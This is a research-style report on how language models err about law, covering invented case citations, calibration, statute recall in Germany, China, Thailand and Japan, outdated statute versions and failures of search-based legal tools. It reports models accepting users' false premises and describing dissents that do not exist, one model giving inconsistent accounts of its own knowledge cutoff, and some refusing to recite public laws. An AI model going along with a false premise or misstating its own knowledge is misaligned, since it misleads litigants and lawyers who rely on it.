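Across all the models, errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Errors also varied with prominence among Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases with PageRank, which gives a case more weight when heavily cited cases cite it. For three of the four models, errors fell steeply only above about the 90th percentile. This fits the account that a model must see a detail many times before retaining it.

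The models did best on Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Courts have had little time to cite the newest decisions, so few copies of their details exist. Very old decisions can still be good law, so a model's poor memory of them could matter in a current case.

Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours, followed by three circuits in the north-east. They did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, although many lawyers consider it the most influential. This result surprised Dahl and colleagues, and suggests that a court's reputation is a poor guide to how well models do on its decisions.

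When the models gave the wrong author for a Supreme Court opinion, they overused a few names. Llama 2 tended to name Justice Story and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean, both of whom served in the nineteenth century.

### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and colleagues tested whether models would correct a mistaken user. They asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in cases where that judge wrote no dissent, and in what year the Supreme Court overruled decisions it has never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the false premise as an error.

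GPT-4 described a nonexistent dissent for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the court of appeals cases, and it gave a year of overruling for 53% of the decisions that had not been overruled. GPT-3.5 invented dissents less often, for 34% and 41% of the cases, but gave a false year of overruling more often, for 82% of the decisions. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise.

Llama 2 accepted at most 3% of the false premises, but it had not learned the law better than the other models. In many answers, it denied that a real judge or case existed. It rejected true premises as readily as false ones, which is why it came last on the ordinary questions.

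False premises are a particular danger for self-represented litigants, who may start from a popular misconception about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) lists a model basing its whole answer on a user's mistaken premise among the most worrying outcomes, and probably the most likely. That judgement about risk is reasonable given these results, but the paper did not test it on real users.

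### Confidence

A model that makes many errors can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence by asking a question ten more times at temperature 1 and counting how many answers matched the original. If eight matched, they put the model's confidence at 80%. They then grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. If only half of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. The average gap is called the expected calibration error.

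All four models were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to them than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time and its gap was 44 points, so it must have repeated its answer in roughly two out of three attempts.

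A statistical correction applied afterwards reduced the gaps to between 3 and 5 points. For Llama 2, it did so by assigning low confidence to every answer, which is accurate but does not help a user choose which answers to check.

Newer models can be overconfident too. In a pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about holdings and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. When none of the listed holdings was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91. The model was given a passage from an opinion, so the result reflects judgement as well as memory.

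### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Lawyers usually ask a model for a draft, in which it selects the cases to cite, and rarely ask who wrote an opinion. Liu and colleagues tested drafting with eight models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each was the default for free ChatGPT users when it was current, so self-represented litigants and many lawyers were likely to use it.

Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained invented citations. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees. It describes her finances and tells the model to cite relevant cases. Eight models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reporter citation belonged to different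 cases.

In the study, the GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from 2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 in a resampling test).

These rates are not comparable to the 58% from the earlier test, because Dahl and colleagues chose the cases at random, whereas a model drafting a document can cite the cases it recalls best.

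GPT-3.5 relied on famous cases. The median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times, while for the GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations into each document. Liu and colleagues measured these changes but did not test their cause. One plausible explanation is that newer models remember more cases, so they can cite lesser-known ones closer to the client's facts instead of relying on landmark cases. Such cases may make for a better argument, but a checker is less likely to recognise them and may have more trouble finding them.

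The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and still had the lowest error rates, so obscurity alone does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Perhaps a model that cites more cases per document also cites some it recalls less well, but the study did not test this.

The more cases a document cites, the more likely it is to contain a false citation, so even a low error rate per citation can mean a high risk for a whole brief. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document had about eleven case citations. If errors were independent, a document with eleven citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at the best GPT-4o rate, 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate and 96% at the GPT-3.5 rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make these figures too high.

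The rates are also minimums, because Liu and colleagues checked only that the case existed and had the right name. They did not count wrong pincites, altered quotations or real cases cited for points they do not support. However, the prompts came from filings in which a model had already made errors, so they may be harder than typical requests.

The study also covered only one company's free default models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. People who pay for a stronger model or use another company's may see a lower or higher rate.

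### Finding the authorities a court relied on

In a more demanding task, the model is given a description of a dispute and has to name the cases that a real court cited. In one question written by Chen and colleagues, police in New Jersey searched a car without a warrant, and a passenger's lawyer wants precedents. The original opinion contains more than a dozen citations, and the model has to produce them.

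The best of the 21 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The score combines precision and recall against the court's list of citations, so citing a real and relevant case lowers the score if the court didn't cite it. A score of 6.8 therefore doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were invented. An experienced lawyer working from memory would probably score low too.

The stronger evidence is that the models usually named a specific authority even when they failed. Chen and colleagues counted how many low-scoring answers did so, including answers to a related task of naming the case behind an anonymised set of facts. The share was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and lowest, at 89%, for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. An instruction not to guess cut the share from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 98% for Mistral 7B.

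GPT-5-mini also stood out at naming the case behind the facts, scoring 74 out of 100. Most models scored between about 34 and 44. The grading gave two points out of five for naming the wrong case, so a model that always did so would score 40.

Models scored higher, between 67 and 96, when they only had to say whether a cited case was the right one. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifying a case is easier than recalling it. They are probably right, but the task may exaggerate the difference. In their published example, the text attributes a rule about probate to a named Utah decision, and the model must then say whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas hospital case for it. A model could answer correctly by comparing the names, without recalling either case.

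### Recognising a holding from its citation

In October 2026, Demir ran a cleaner test of recognition that included models released that year. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short bracketed statement of what the cited case held. Each question removes that statement and offers five holdings to choose from: the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded ones from other cases.

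Normally the model also sees the surrounding passage, which often reveals the answer. One example in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) concerns the Coast Guard's power to search ships. Only one of the five options mentions searches on the high seas, and all eight models tested chose it.

Demir removed the passage from 406 questions and showed the models only the citation and the five answer options. A model with no memory of the case should be right about 20% of the time. The table compares the results on these questions with those from the normal test and from a version in which invented names and citations replaced the real ones.

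| Model | Citation only | Full passage | Passage with invented names and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4% | 88.7% | 85.5% |
| pplx-decider | 71.2% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.0% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.0% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.7% | 70.7% | 67.5% |

The two strongest models, from Google and Perplexity, picked the right holding nearly three times in four, but some of those answers must have been lucky. If a model picks at random among the five choices whenever it doesn't recall the holding, a score of 74.4% means it recalled about 68% of the holdings. The same calculation gives about 18% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the table. All of these models cost less than a dollar per thousand questions, so their makers' most capable models may well do better.

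These results suggest that newer models have learned a great deal of case law, but the test is easier than drafting for three reasons. CaseHOLD includes only cases that a later judge thought worth summarising, which excludes the many rulings that nobody cites. The summaries come from published opinions, so a model may have seen the exact words in training. Most importantly, the model receives the citation and only has to recognise the holding among five options. A lawyer who asks for support on a legal point needs the model to start from the holding and produce the correct volume and page, without a list to choose from.

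The last column of the table shows how much memory helps when the model has the passage. Arvin designed this comparison to test whether models were repeating opinions they had memorised. A model rewrote each passage with fictitious names and citations, changing about 10% of a typical text. GPT-4o's score, on a measure close to accuracy, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and its answers stayed the same 88% of the time. Demir repeated the experiment with ten models, whose scores fell by between 0.5 and 5.7 percentage points.

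The models therefore answer the standard test mainly by reading the passage, so their high scores are weak evidence of whether they could cite the case unaided.

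## What models recall of statutes, and what happens when the law changes

Most of the tests described so far concern American court opinions. In Germany, Thailand and China, legal arguments usually start from a numbered provision in a code, and recalling a provision is a different task from recalling a case.

A much-quoted section of a statute should be easier for a model to memorise than a court's holding. Everyone who quotes the section copies the same words, so the training data contains many identical copies of it, whereas people can summarise a holding in many ways.

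Statutes also number their provisions in sequence, so a wrong number usually belongs to another real provision. In a code with 1,260 articles, any number a model guesses within that range matches a real article, whether or not that article applies.

The third difference is that legislatures can amend statutes. A published opinion keeps its text and citation even after a later court overrules it. But a legislature can change the words of a section without changing its number, or move the same words to a new number. The training data may therefore contain several versions of one section, and a model has to match each version to a date as well as a number.

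### False laws and false precedents in the same answers

An experiment with the Japanese bar exam allows a fairly direct comparison of errors about statutes and cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions to three older models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question under three kinds of prompt, for a total of 189 answers. A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the quoted content contradicted the source.

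About 14.8% of the mentions of laws were false (381 of 2,575), compared with 66.9% of the mentions of precedents (295 of 441). The same models made both kinds of mention in the same essays, so the gap fits the idea that statutes are easier to memorise.

However, o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions, so the totals mostly reflect that one model. When the prompt contained only the question, o3 mentioned 681 laws and precedents, of which 35% were false, while GPT-4o mentioned 103, of which 12% were false. Among subjects, criminal procedure had the fewest mentions and the highest share of false ones, at 41%, while administrative law had the lowest share, at 15%.

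Some prompts included only sample answers, and others also included the text of the relevant statutes. Adding the statutes reduced the share of false mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. These shares combine laws and precedents, and the text of a statute does little to help a model recall a precedent.

### Reciting German provisions

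A more direct test of memory is to give a model the number of a provision and ask for its text. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 models and 200 German provisions, without documents or a search tool. Half of the provisions are those cited most often in the reference solutions to 81 public-law exam cases, and the other half are those that appear in the most German court decisions. The researchers identified each provision only by the name of the law and the number, such as section 154 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. They asked for the exact current wording, or a detailed summary if the model could not reproduce the text.

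The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much two texts overlap. It finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words, the official text has m words and the answer has n words, the score is:

score = 100 × 2L ÷ (m + n)

Suppose a made-up provision reads "The owner must repair the boiler within 14 days of notice", which has 11 words, and a model answers "The owner must repair the boiler within 30 days", which has 9. The shared series is "The owner must repair the boiler within days", which has 8 words, so the score is 100 × 16 ÷ 20, or 80. A tenant would care far more about the wrong number of days than about the missing words "of notice", but the measure treats every word alike. It also gives no credit for a correct paraphrase such as "Owners have two weeks to fix a broken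 heater", which would score zero because it shares no exact words with the provision ("Owners" does not match "owner").

The table shows the scores of seven of the 32 models.

| Model | Provisions from exam solutions | Provisions courts cite most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 36.1 |
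| GPT-5-mini | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 90 on the provisions that courts cite most often, which means it reproduced most of them almost word for word. Half of the models scored about 20 or less on the exam provisions and about 17 or less on the others. Any two German legal texts share some common words, so a score near 10 probably shows no memory of the provision. GPT-5-mini was unusually good at naming American cases from their facts but scored close to the middle of the field here, so skill with one country's law does not guarantee knowledge of another's.

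The test used one official text per provision, so a model that perfectly recited an older version would lose points. The score does not show whether a model recalled an outdated text or misremembered the current one.

The same models also wrote full legal opinions on the 81 exam cases, and the models that recited the exam provisions well tended to write better opinions. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0.75 after the researchers controlled for general ability. But giving seven of the models the text of the provisions they needed raised their opinions' scores by only about 2 to 6 points out of 100. The ability to recite provisions therefore probably comes with wider knowledge of the law, such as when a provision applies, that the text alone does not supply.

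In these opinions, the models left out far more provisions than they wrongly added. They cited 14.5 provisions on average, compared with 52 in the reference solution. On average, 56% of the provisions a model cited were also in the reference solution, but these made up only 16% of the reference solution's provisions. Someone who checks only the provisions a model cited would not notice the missing ones.

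### Article, paragraph and subparagraph

Lawyers often need to cite a smaller unit than a whole article. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recall these smaller units, using all 306 national statutes of China in 424 dated versions, divided into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model receives the text of a provision and the version of the law, and must give the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. In the other, it receives the numbers and must give the text.

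The ten models tested date from early 2025 or before. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro named the right article most often, 58.8% of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 with 55.8%. Qwen2.5-Max was fourth with 24.1%. All four are Chinese, and OpenAI's models did much worse. OpenAI's o1 came last, partly because it often declined to answer, which the test counted as a failure.

Averaged over the models, answers gave both the right article and the right paragraph only about a third as often as they gave the right article. One likely reason is that Chinese statutes number their articles but not their paragraphs. A lawyer has to count to find paragraph 3, and a model that has memorised the words may not have learned which paragraph they are in.

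The answers of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models in the test, show what goes wrong when a model recites from memory:

- Asked for Article 45 of the Advertising Law, which requires website operators and others to stop illegal advertisements they know about, it gave the right text and then added the fines from Article 64.
- In Article 20 of the Patent Law, it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures", a change that few readers would notice.
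- For Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, it produced a rule about travellers stranded by disasters or equipment failures. The real article concerns foreigners with permanent residence, and the rule does not appear in any version of the law.
- Asked for a paragraph of the Civil Procedure Law as it stood in June 2017, it gave text from a much older version.

The first error resembles the blending of similar sources described earlier, because both passages are real and come from the same law. A client could conclude that Article 45 itself imposes a fine.

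Xu and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek-R1 for refusing to recite public laws. Some of the refusals concerned laws from 2023 and 2024, and a model should decline to recite a new law it has not seen. But DeepSeek-R1 gave inconsistent cutoff dates for its knowledge, October 2023 in one answer and July 2024 in another. It cited the July 2024 cutoff as the reason it could not recite a law from April 2024, which it should have known if that cutoff was correct. Users therefore cannot rely on a model's stated cutoff to judge how recent its legal knowledge is.

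### Invented sections of Thai law

Some of the newest models hardly ever invent statutes, while others still do so often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decisions of three Thai courts. In the memory test, each model received the facts, the question and the date of the decision, and had to cite the sections that applied. A program looked up each cited section in a collection covering 5,912 laws and 106,041 sections. It counted a citation as invented if the law was not in the collection or had no such section. It left out citations that it could not check against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations.

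| Model | Invented citations from memory |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The two Nemotron models in the table are small open-weight models from Nvidia, which anyone can download and run. A law firm that runs such a model on its own computers to protect client data could face a very different risk from a firm that uses Claude Fable.

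Across all the models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations (82%) named a law that was not in the collection. The other 3,606 cited a real law but a section it does not have. This split is to be expected, since guessed section numbers often turn out to be real and guessed titles rarely do. The two Nemotron models produced most of the invented laws, so the proportion could be quite different for other models.

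A model can cite a real section that is the wrong one for the case, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the models' citations with the sections that the court had relied on. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining precision (the share of the model's citations that match the court's) with recall (the share of the court's sections that the model cited). Answering from memory, the large providers' proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, although the strongest of them invented almost no sections. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because an answer can cite a relevant section that the court had no need to mention. Only five of the 20 open-weight models scored above 0.2.

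The researchers also had three language models grade whole answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, and took the median grade for each answer. The scale covers both the verdict and the reasoning, and an answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, which counts as "good" on the scale, while the open-weight models scored between 0.95 and 3.92.

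### How much of the law changes

These counts of invented sections don't show whether the model used the right version of a law. The collection holds old versions as well as current ones, so a citation to a repealed law can be counted as real.

Old versions of statutes matter because many court decisions cite sections that have since changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions, the earliest from 1935, by four Thai courts or groups of courts. They compared the text of each cited section on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the legislature had since amended or repealed at least one cited section. The share was 67% for the Supreme Court, 62% for the Constitutional Court, 43% for the administrative courts and 23% for a specialised court of appeal whose decisions go back only to 2016.

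Recent decisions are affected too. Half of the Supreme Court's decisions from the 2010s cited a section that the legislature rewrote within five years. Of the 1,031 Acts the Thai Parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed earlier Acts.

The share of individual citations that are out of date is lower than these figures, because a decision counts as changed if any section it cites has changed. In the researchers' own set of 1,670 test questions, 71% rely on at least one changed section, but about 65% of the individual citations are still current. Many amendments also leave the rule unchanged.

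After a statute is amended, a model may answer a question about current law with the old text it memorised. It may also answer a question about past events with the current text, although a court deciding a dispute about an old contract or an old crime may have to apply the earlier version. Always using the newest text prevents only the first error.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal tests for language models from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of a law. Their own earlier test of Thai law used the 2024 text, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current law. One of these was to the section on the minimum age for marriage, so a model could lose points for giving the current age.

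### One section, two answers

A Thai Supreme Court decision from 2014 shows how the version of a statute can reverse the answer to a legal question. An insured woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and had not named a beneficiary. Her sister claimed the Social Security Fund's lump-sum old-age benefit.

The answer depends on section 77 quater of the Social Security Act. The Latin suffix marks a section that the legislature inserted between two existing sections. The version in force in 2014 dated from 1999. It listed the relatives who could receive the money, including the children and the spouse but not siblings. The court therefore rejected the claim.

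In 2015, the legislature rewrote the section. If none of the relatives in the original list exists, the money now goes to siblings, then half-siblings, then grandparents and so on.

When the researchers gave a model the 1999 text, it correctly answered that the sister was not an heir, but when they gave it the current text, it answered that she was first in line to inherit. The second answer follows from the text the model read and would be right for a death today, but it is wrong for this case.

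A model that remembered only the 1999 text would make the opposite mistake. If a woman's sister died this year in the same circumstances, it would wrongly tell her that she had no claim.

### What the wrong version costs

To measure this effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on all 1,670 questions. Each model received the sections that the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the day of the decision and once in the current version. The table shows how many points out of 10 the models lost on average when given the current version.

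| What has happened to the cited law since the decision | Questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code, on divorce, is an example of new wording with the same rule. The 1976 text divides the marital property equally between "the man and the woman", which the 2025 text changes to the spouses. A question about who gets half of two plots of land has the same answer under both.

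The loss was largest for repealed law because the current statute book had no text of the repealed section for the model to read.

For most questions, the verdict did not change despite the average loss of 0.45 points. Across the amended sections, the share of answers that agreed with the court fell only from 59.2% to 57.6%. For repealed law, it fell from 58.4% to 53.9%. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning in answers that still reached the right verdict. But an average over hundreds of questions is a poor guide to a single client's case, and the sister's claim shows that using the wrong version of a law can make someone lose the whole case.

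Better models lost more points. On repealed law, Meta's Muse Glimmer, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points, while the Thai model OpenThai 2.0 Legal lost 0.27. Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that strong models base their answers on the text they receive, so a wrong text harms their answers more. They conclude that the loss will grow as models improve. That is plausible, but they did not run this comparison on the leading proprietary models. A model that can recall Thai law as well as Claude Fable 5.1 might detect that the text is too recent for the case and recall the earlier version.

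The experiment also measured only the effect of reading the wrong version of a law, so it does not show how often models remember the wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 did so in its answer about the Civil Procedure Law, even though the question gave a date, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Why a check of section numbers misses the error

Looking up section 77 quater would not separate the two answers about the sister's claim, since the section exists and concerns the right payment.

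The experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. The models mostly still cited the right sections, but they applied the wrong text. On the 428 questions where the rule had changed, the current text lowered the score for the whole answer by 0.45 points out of 10 and the score for citing the right sections by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Looking only for large changes in wording can also miss changes that matter. Section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act protects people who acquired property in good faith before the bankruptcy petition. The 1941 text protected them from "the two preceding sections", which are sections 114 and 115. The 1999 text mentions only section 115. In a 1996 case, the court had revoked a sale under section 114, so whether section 116 could protect the buyer depended on that cross-reference.

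Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the wording each amendment changed. Amendments that changed only the wording barely lowered scores, whether the edits were large or small. Amendments that changed the rule lowered scores by 0.54 points when the edit was larger than the median, and still lowered them by 0.21 points when it was smaller. A program can show a lawyer where two versions differ, but someone has to work out whether the difference matters for the case. To choose the right version, the checker also needs the date of the events, which the citation does not give.

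### What extra legal training adds

One possible remedy is to train a general model further on the law of a particular country, which developers call post-training. So far, the improvement has been clearer in how some models use legal texts than in what they remember of them.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each of nine models with extra Thai or legal training to its base model or a closely related one. When answering from memory, three gained about half a point out of 10, and the other six scored about the same or slightly worse. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its developer trained on Thai legal text, scored 0.05 points below its base model. The gap grew to 0.86 points when it received the relevant sections, so the extra training seems to have harmed its ability to apply them.

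Answering from memory, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.17 points lower than its base model, but it scored 0.59 points higher when given the court's sections. It also invented fewer citations than the base model (11.1% versus 14.9%). The researchers conclude that the legal training taught the model to search for and apply the law, but not the law itself.

Training on one field of law may not carry over to another. The German exam study included SteuerLLM, a model adapted to German tax law. It ranked 25th of 32 on public-law opinions, below three of four general models of similar size. Its scores for reciting provisions were also low, at 14 and 17. Zubaer and colleagues did not test it on tax law, so these results do not show that the training failed.

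A Chinese experiment had much better results. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in two stages. The model first learned from 2.73 million examples they had built from Chinese judicial documents, each with a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then practised answering, with a main reward that depended on the final result. The researchers also used six additional rewards, one at a time, for matters such as citation format, whether the cited statutes are real, and whether the conclusion fits them.

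On a test of applying the right statutory provisions, the model's score rose from 0.315 to 0.667 after the first stage and to 0.689 after the second. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.644. Nearly all of the model's gain came from the first stage, before it received any reward for citing real statutes.

The reward for real statutes helped only at first. Hu and colleagues had expected some rewards to stop helping, so their method drops a reward when progress stalls, returns to the best earlier state of the model and moves on to the next reward. With this procedure, the average score over all tasks was 0.7786, compared with 0.7684 for the main reward alone and 0.7671 for all the rewards used together throughout. These scores measure the quality of answers, not how often the model invents a statute, so they do not show how much the reward reduced invention.

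The Chinese model may have gained more than the Thai ones because its training closely resembled the test. Its training included millions of examples that went from the facts of a case to its result, and the test, which some of the same researchers built, uses real cases of the same kind. The Thai comparisons used general-purpose models.

A model trained on past judgments can learn outdated law, because each judgment applies the law of its time. If Chinese judgments are like Thai ones in this respect, many of the training examples cite provisions that the legislature has since changed. A 2019 judgment about a loan would usually apply the Contract Law, which the Civil Code replaced in 2021. A reward that checked only whether a statute had ever existed would accept a citation to the Contract Law.

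## Why search-based legal tools still make errors

Extra training has had mixed results in teaching models the law, and it cannot keep up with every amendment. Retrieval avoids both problems in principle, because the model can read the law instead of recalling it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare this to answering questions with an open book in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They tested three commercial tools that worked this way in 2024 and found false or wrongly supported statements in 17% to 33% of the answers. Errors can arise at every step between the question and the answer.

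### From a question to an answer with links

The search system that Zubaer and colleagues built for their German exam cases has the usual steps.

The system first turns the case into search queries. The facts of an exam case average 924 words and mention hardly any law, so they make a poor query. A language model therefore rewrites each case as three to five short legal concepts or questions. With these queries, the system found three times as many of the needed provisions as with the raw text.

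For each query, the system then searches 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law in two ways. One search looks for provisions that share words with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other converts the query and the provisions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings.

The two searches produce two rankings, which the system merges by giving each provision a score:

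score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

A provision that ranks fifth by both words and meaning scores 2/65, or about 0.031. One that ranks first by words but fortieth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, so it ranks lower in the merged list. The system merges the results of the different queries in the same way and puts the ten highest-scoring passages into the prompt, each labelled with its citation.

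The model then writes its answer, and commercial tools link the citations to documents in their databases. The retrieved passages make a correct answer more likely, but the model can still write an answer that doesn't follow from them.

### Sources the search does not find

A search cannot find a document that is not in the collection. Zubaer and colleagues first used a collection of German federal law, which contained only 54.2% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. Much of German public law is state law, and adding 7,008 articles of Bavarian law raised the share to 91.3%. A user of the first version could have received a fluent answer based on federal law, with no sign that a Bavarian statute governed the case.

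Even with the larger collection, the basic search found only 3.5% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. Those solutions cite 52 provisions on average, so a search that returns ten passages could find at most about 19% of them. The best of eight search methods returned fifty passages and found 23.9%.

Zubaer and colleagues think vocabulary is part of the problem. An exam case raises legal doctrines, but statutes rarely name the doctrines they contain. In the researchers' collections, doctrinal terms appear in 0.39% of statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions. Searching the statutes for a doctrine by name may therefore miss the section it comes from.

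One alternative did better without search: a model listed the provisions it predicted would apply, and the system looked them up by number. This found 9.0% of the cited provisions, although it did worse than the basic search on state law. Because the model supplies the numbers from memory, this kind of tool never looks up a provision that the model doesn't recall.

The collection a tool searches can also contain invented opinions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about invented citations, the judge attached one of the fake opinions to his own decision as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, both added the full text of the fake opinion to their databases, with links to its citations. Within a few days, they replaced the text with an image. A tool that searched either database before then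 could have retrieved the fake opinion from a trusted source.

### Similar words, different law

Search systems rank passages mainly by how similar they are to the query. Magesh and colleagues point out that whether a passage applies to a dispute also depends on the court, the date and any special conditions in the rule.

In one test, Lexis+ AI, a tool from LexisNexis, was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts when they did something morally wrong. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term.

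Another answer from Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. The test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked instead to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and had not been overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether the linked case had been overruled would have missed the error.

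Filtering the search by date can help with some of these problems. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models a search tool for Thai statutes, once with the current law and once with the law in force on the day of the court's decision. Searches of the current law had a 40% success rate in finding the sections the court relied on, compared with 48% for searches of the law from the decision date. Using the law from the decision date raised the average score by 0.47 points out of 10 on questions about repealed law and by 0.11 points on questions about amended law.

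The researchers recommend keeping repealed sections in the collection and applying the date filter in the search software rather than in the instructions to the model. In the experiment, the date came from the court's decision, but a client's question may not include a date.

### Misread passages

A tool can find the right document and still misstate what it says. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's review of the commercial study, repeats two examples. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled that case. An opinion that overrules a case usually explains the old rule first, so a model can pick up the explanation and miss the rejection that follows. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

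Language models can make mistakes even when copying text. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and a version of it that they had trained to argue from statutory text, on 195 questions about Canadian federal statutes. A program compared every quotation in the answers with the statute, ignoring differences in spacing and accepting quotations assembled from separate parts of the text.

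| Model | Statute in the prompt | Quotations | Not found in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained version | Yes | 344 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57 | 21.1% |
| Trained version | No | 273 | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 184 | 96.7% |

Supplying the statute removed most of the false quotations, but about one in five quotations still did not appear in the text the model was given. The training made the model quote far more often, but its quotations were not much more reliable. Without the statute, the trained model also wrote fluent legal prose around its false quotations, while the original model often gave incomplete or malformed answers that a reader would distrust. Both models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may copy more accurately.

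### Answers from memory despite the search

A model may also fail to use the retrieved passage. Magesh and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a special rule conflicts with a general one. If the training data contained far more text about the general rule, the model may apply it even though the passage contains the special rule.

In one condition of the German experiment, the system skipped the search and gave the models 91% of the provisions that the reference solution cites. The best of the seven models tested still cited only 41% of the solution's provisions in its answer.

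Other models have a search tool but never use it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues let each model decide when to search, and four of their 33 models never did. Another searched on only one question in three. Users of a product built on a model that never searches might assume that its citations come from the database when they all come from the model's memory.

### A real link under a false statement

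These tools attach a source as the last step, and a working link can make a false answer look verified. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool named *Luther v. Locke* and gave a citation that leads to a real decision from Virginia. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that decision, and hardly any court has cited it. The search probably matched the name "Luther".

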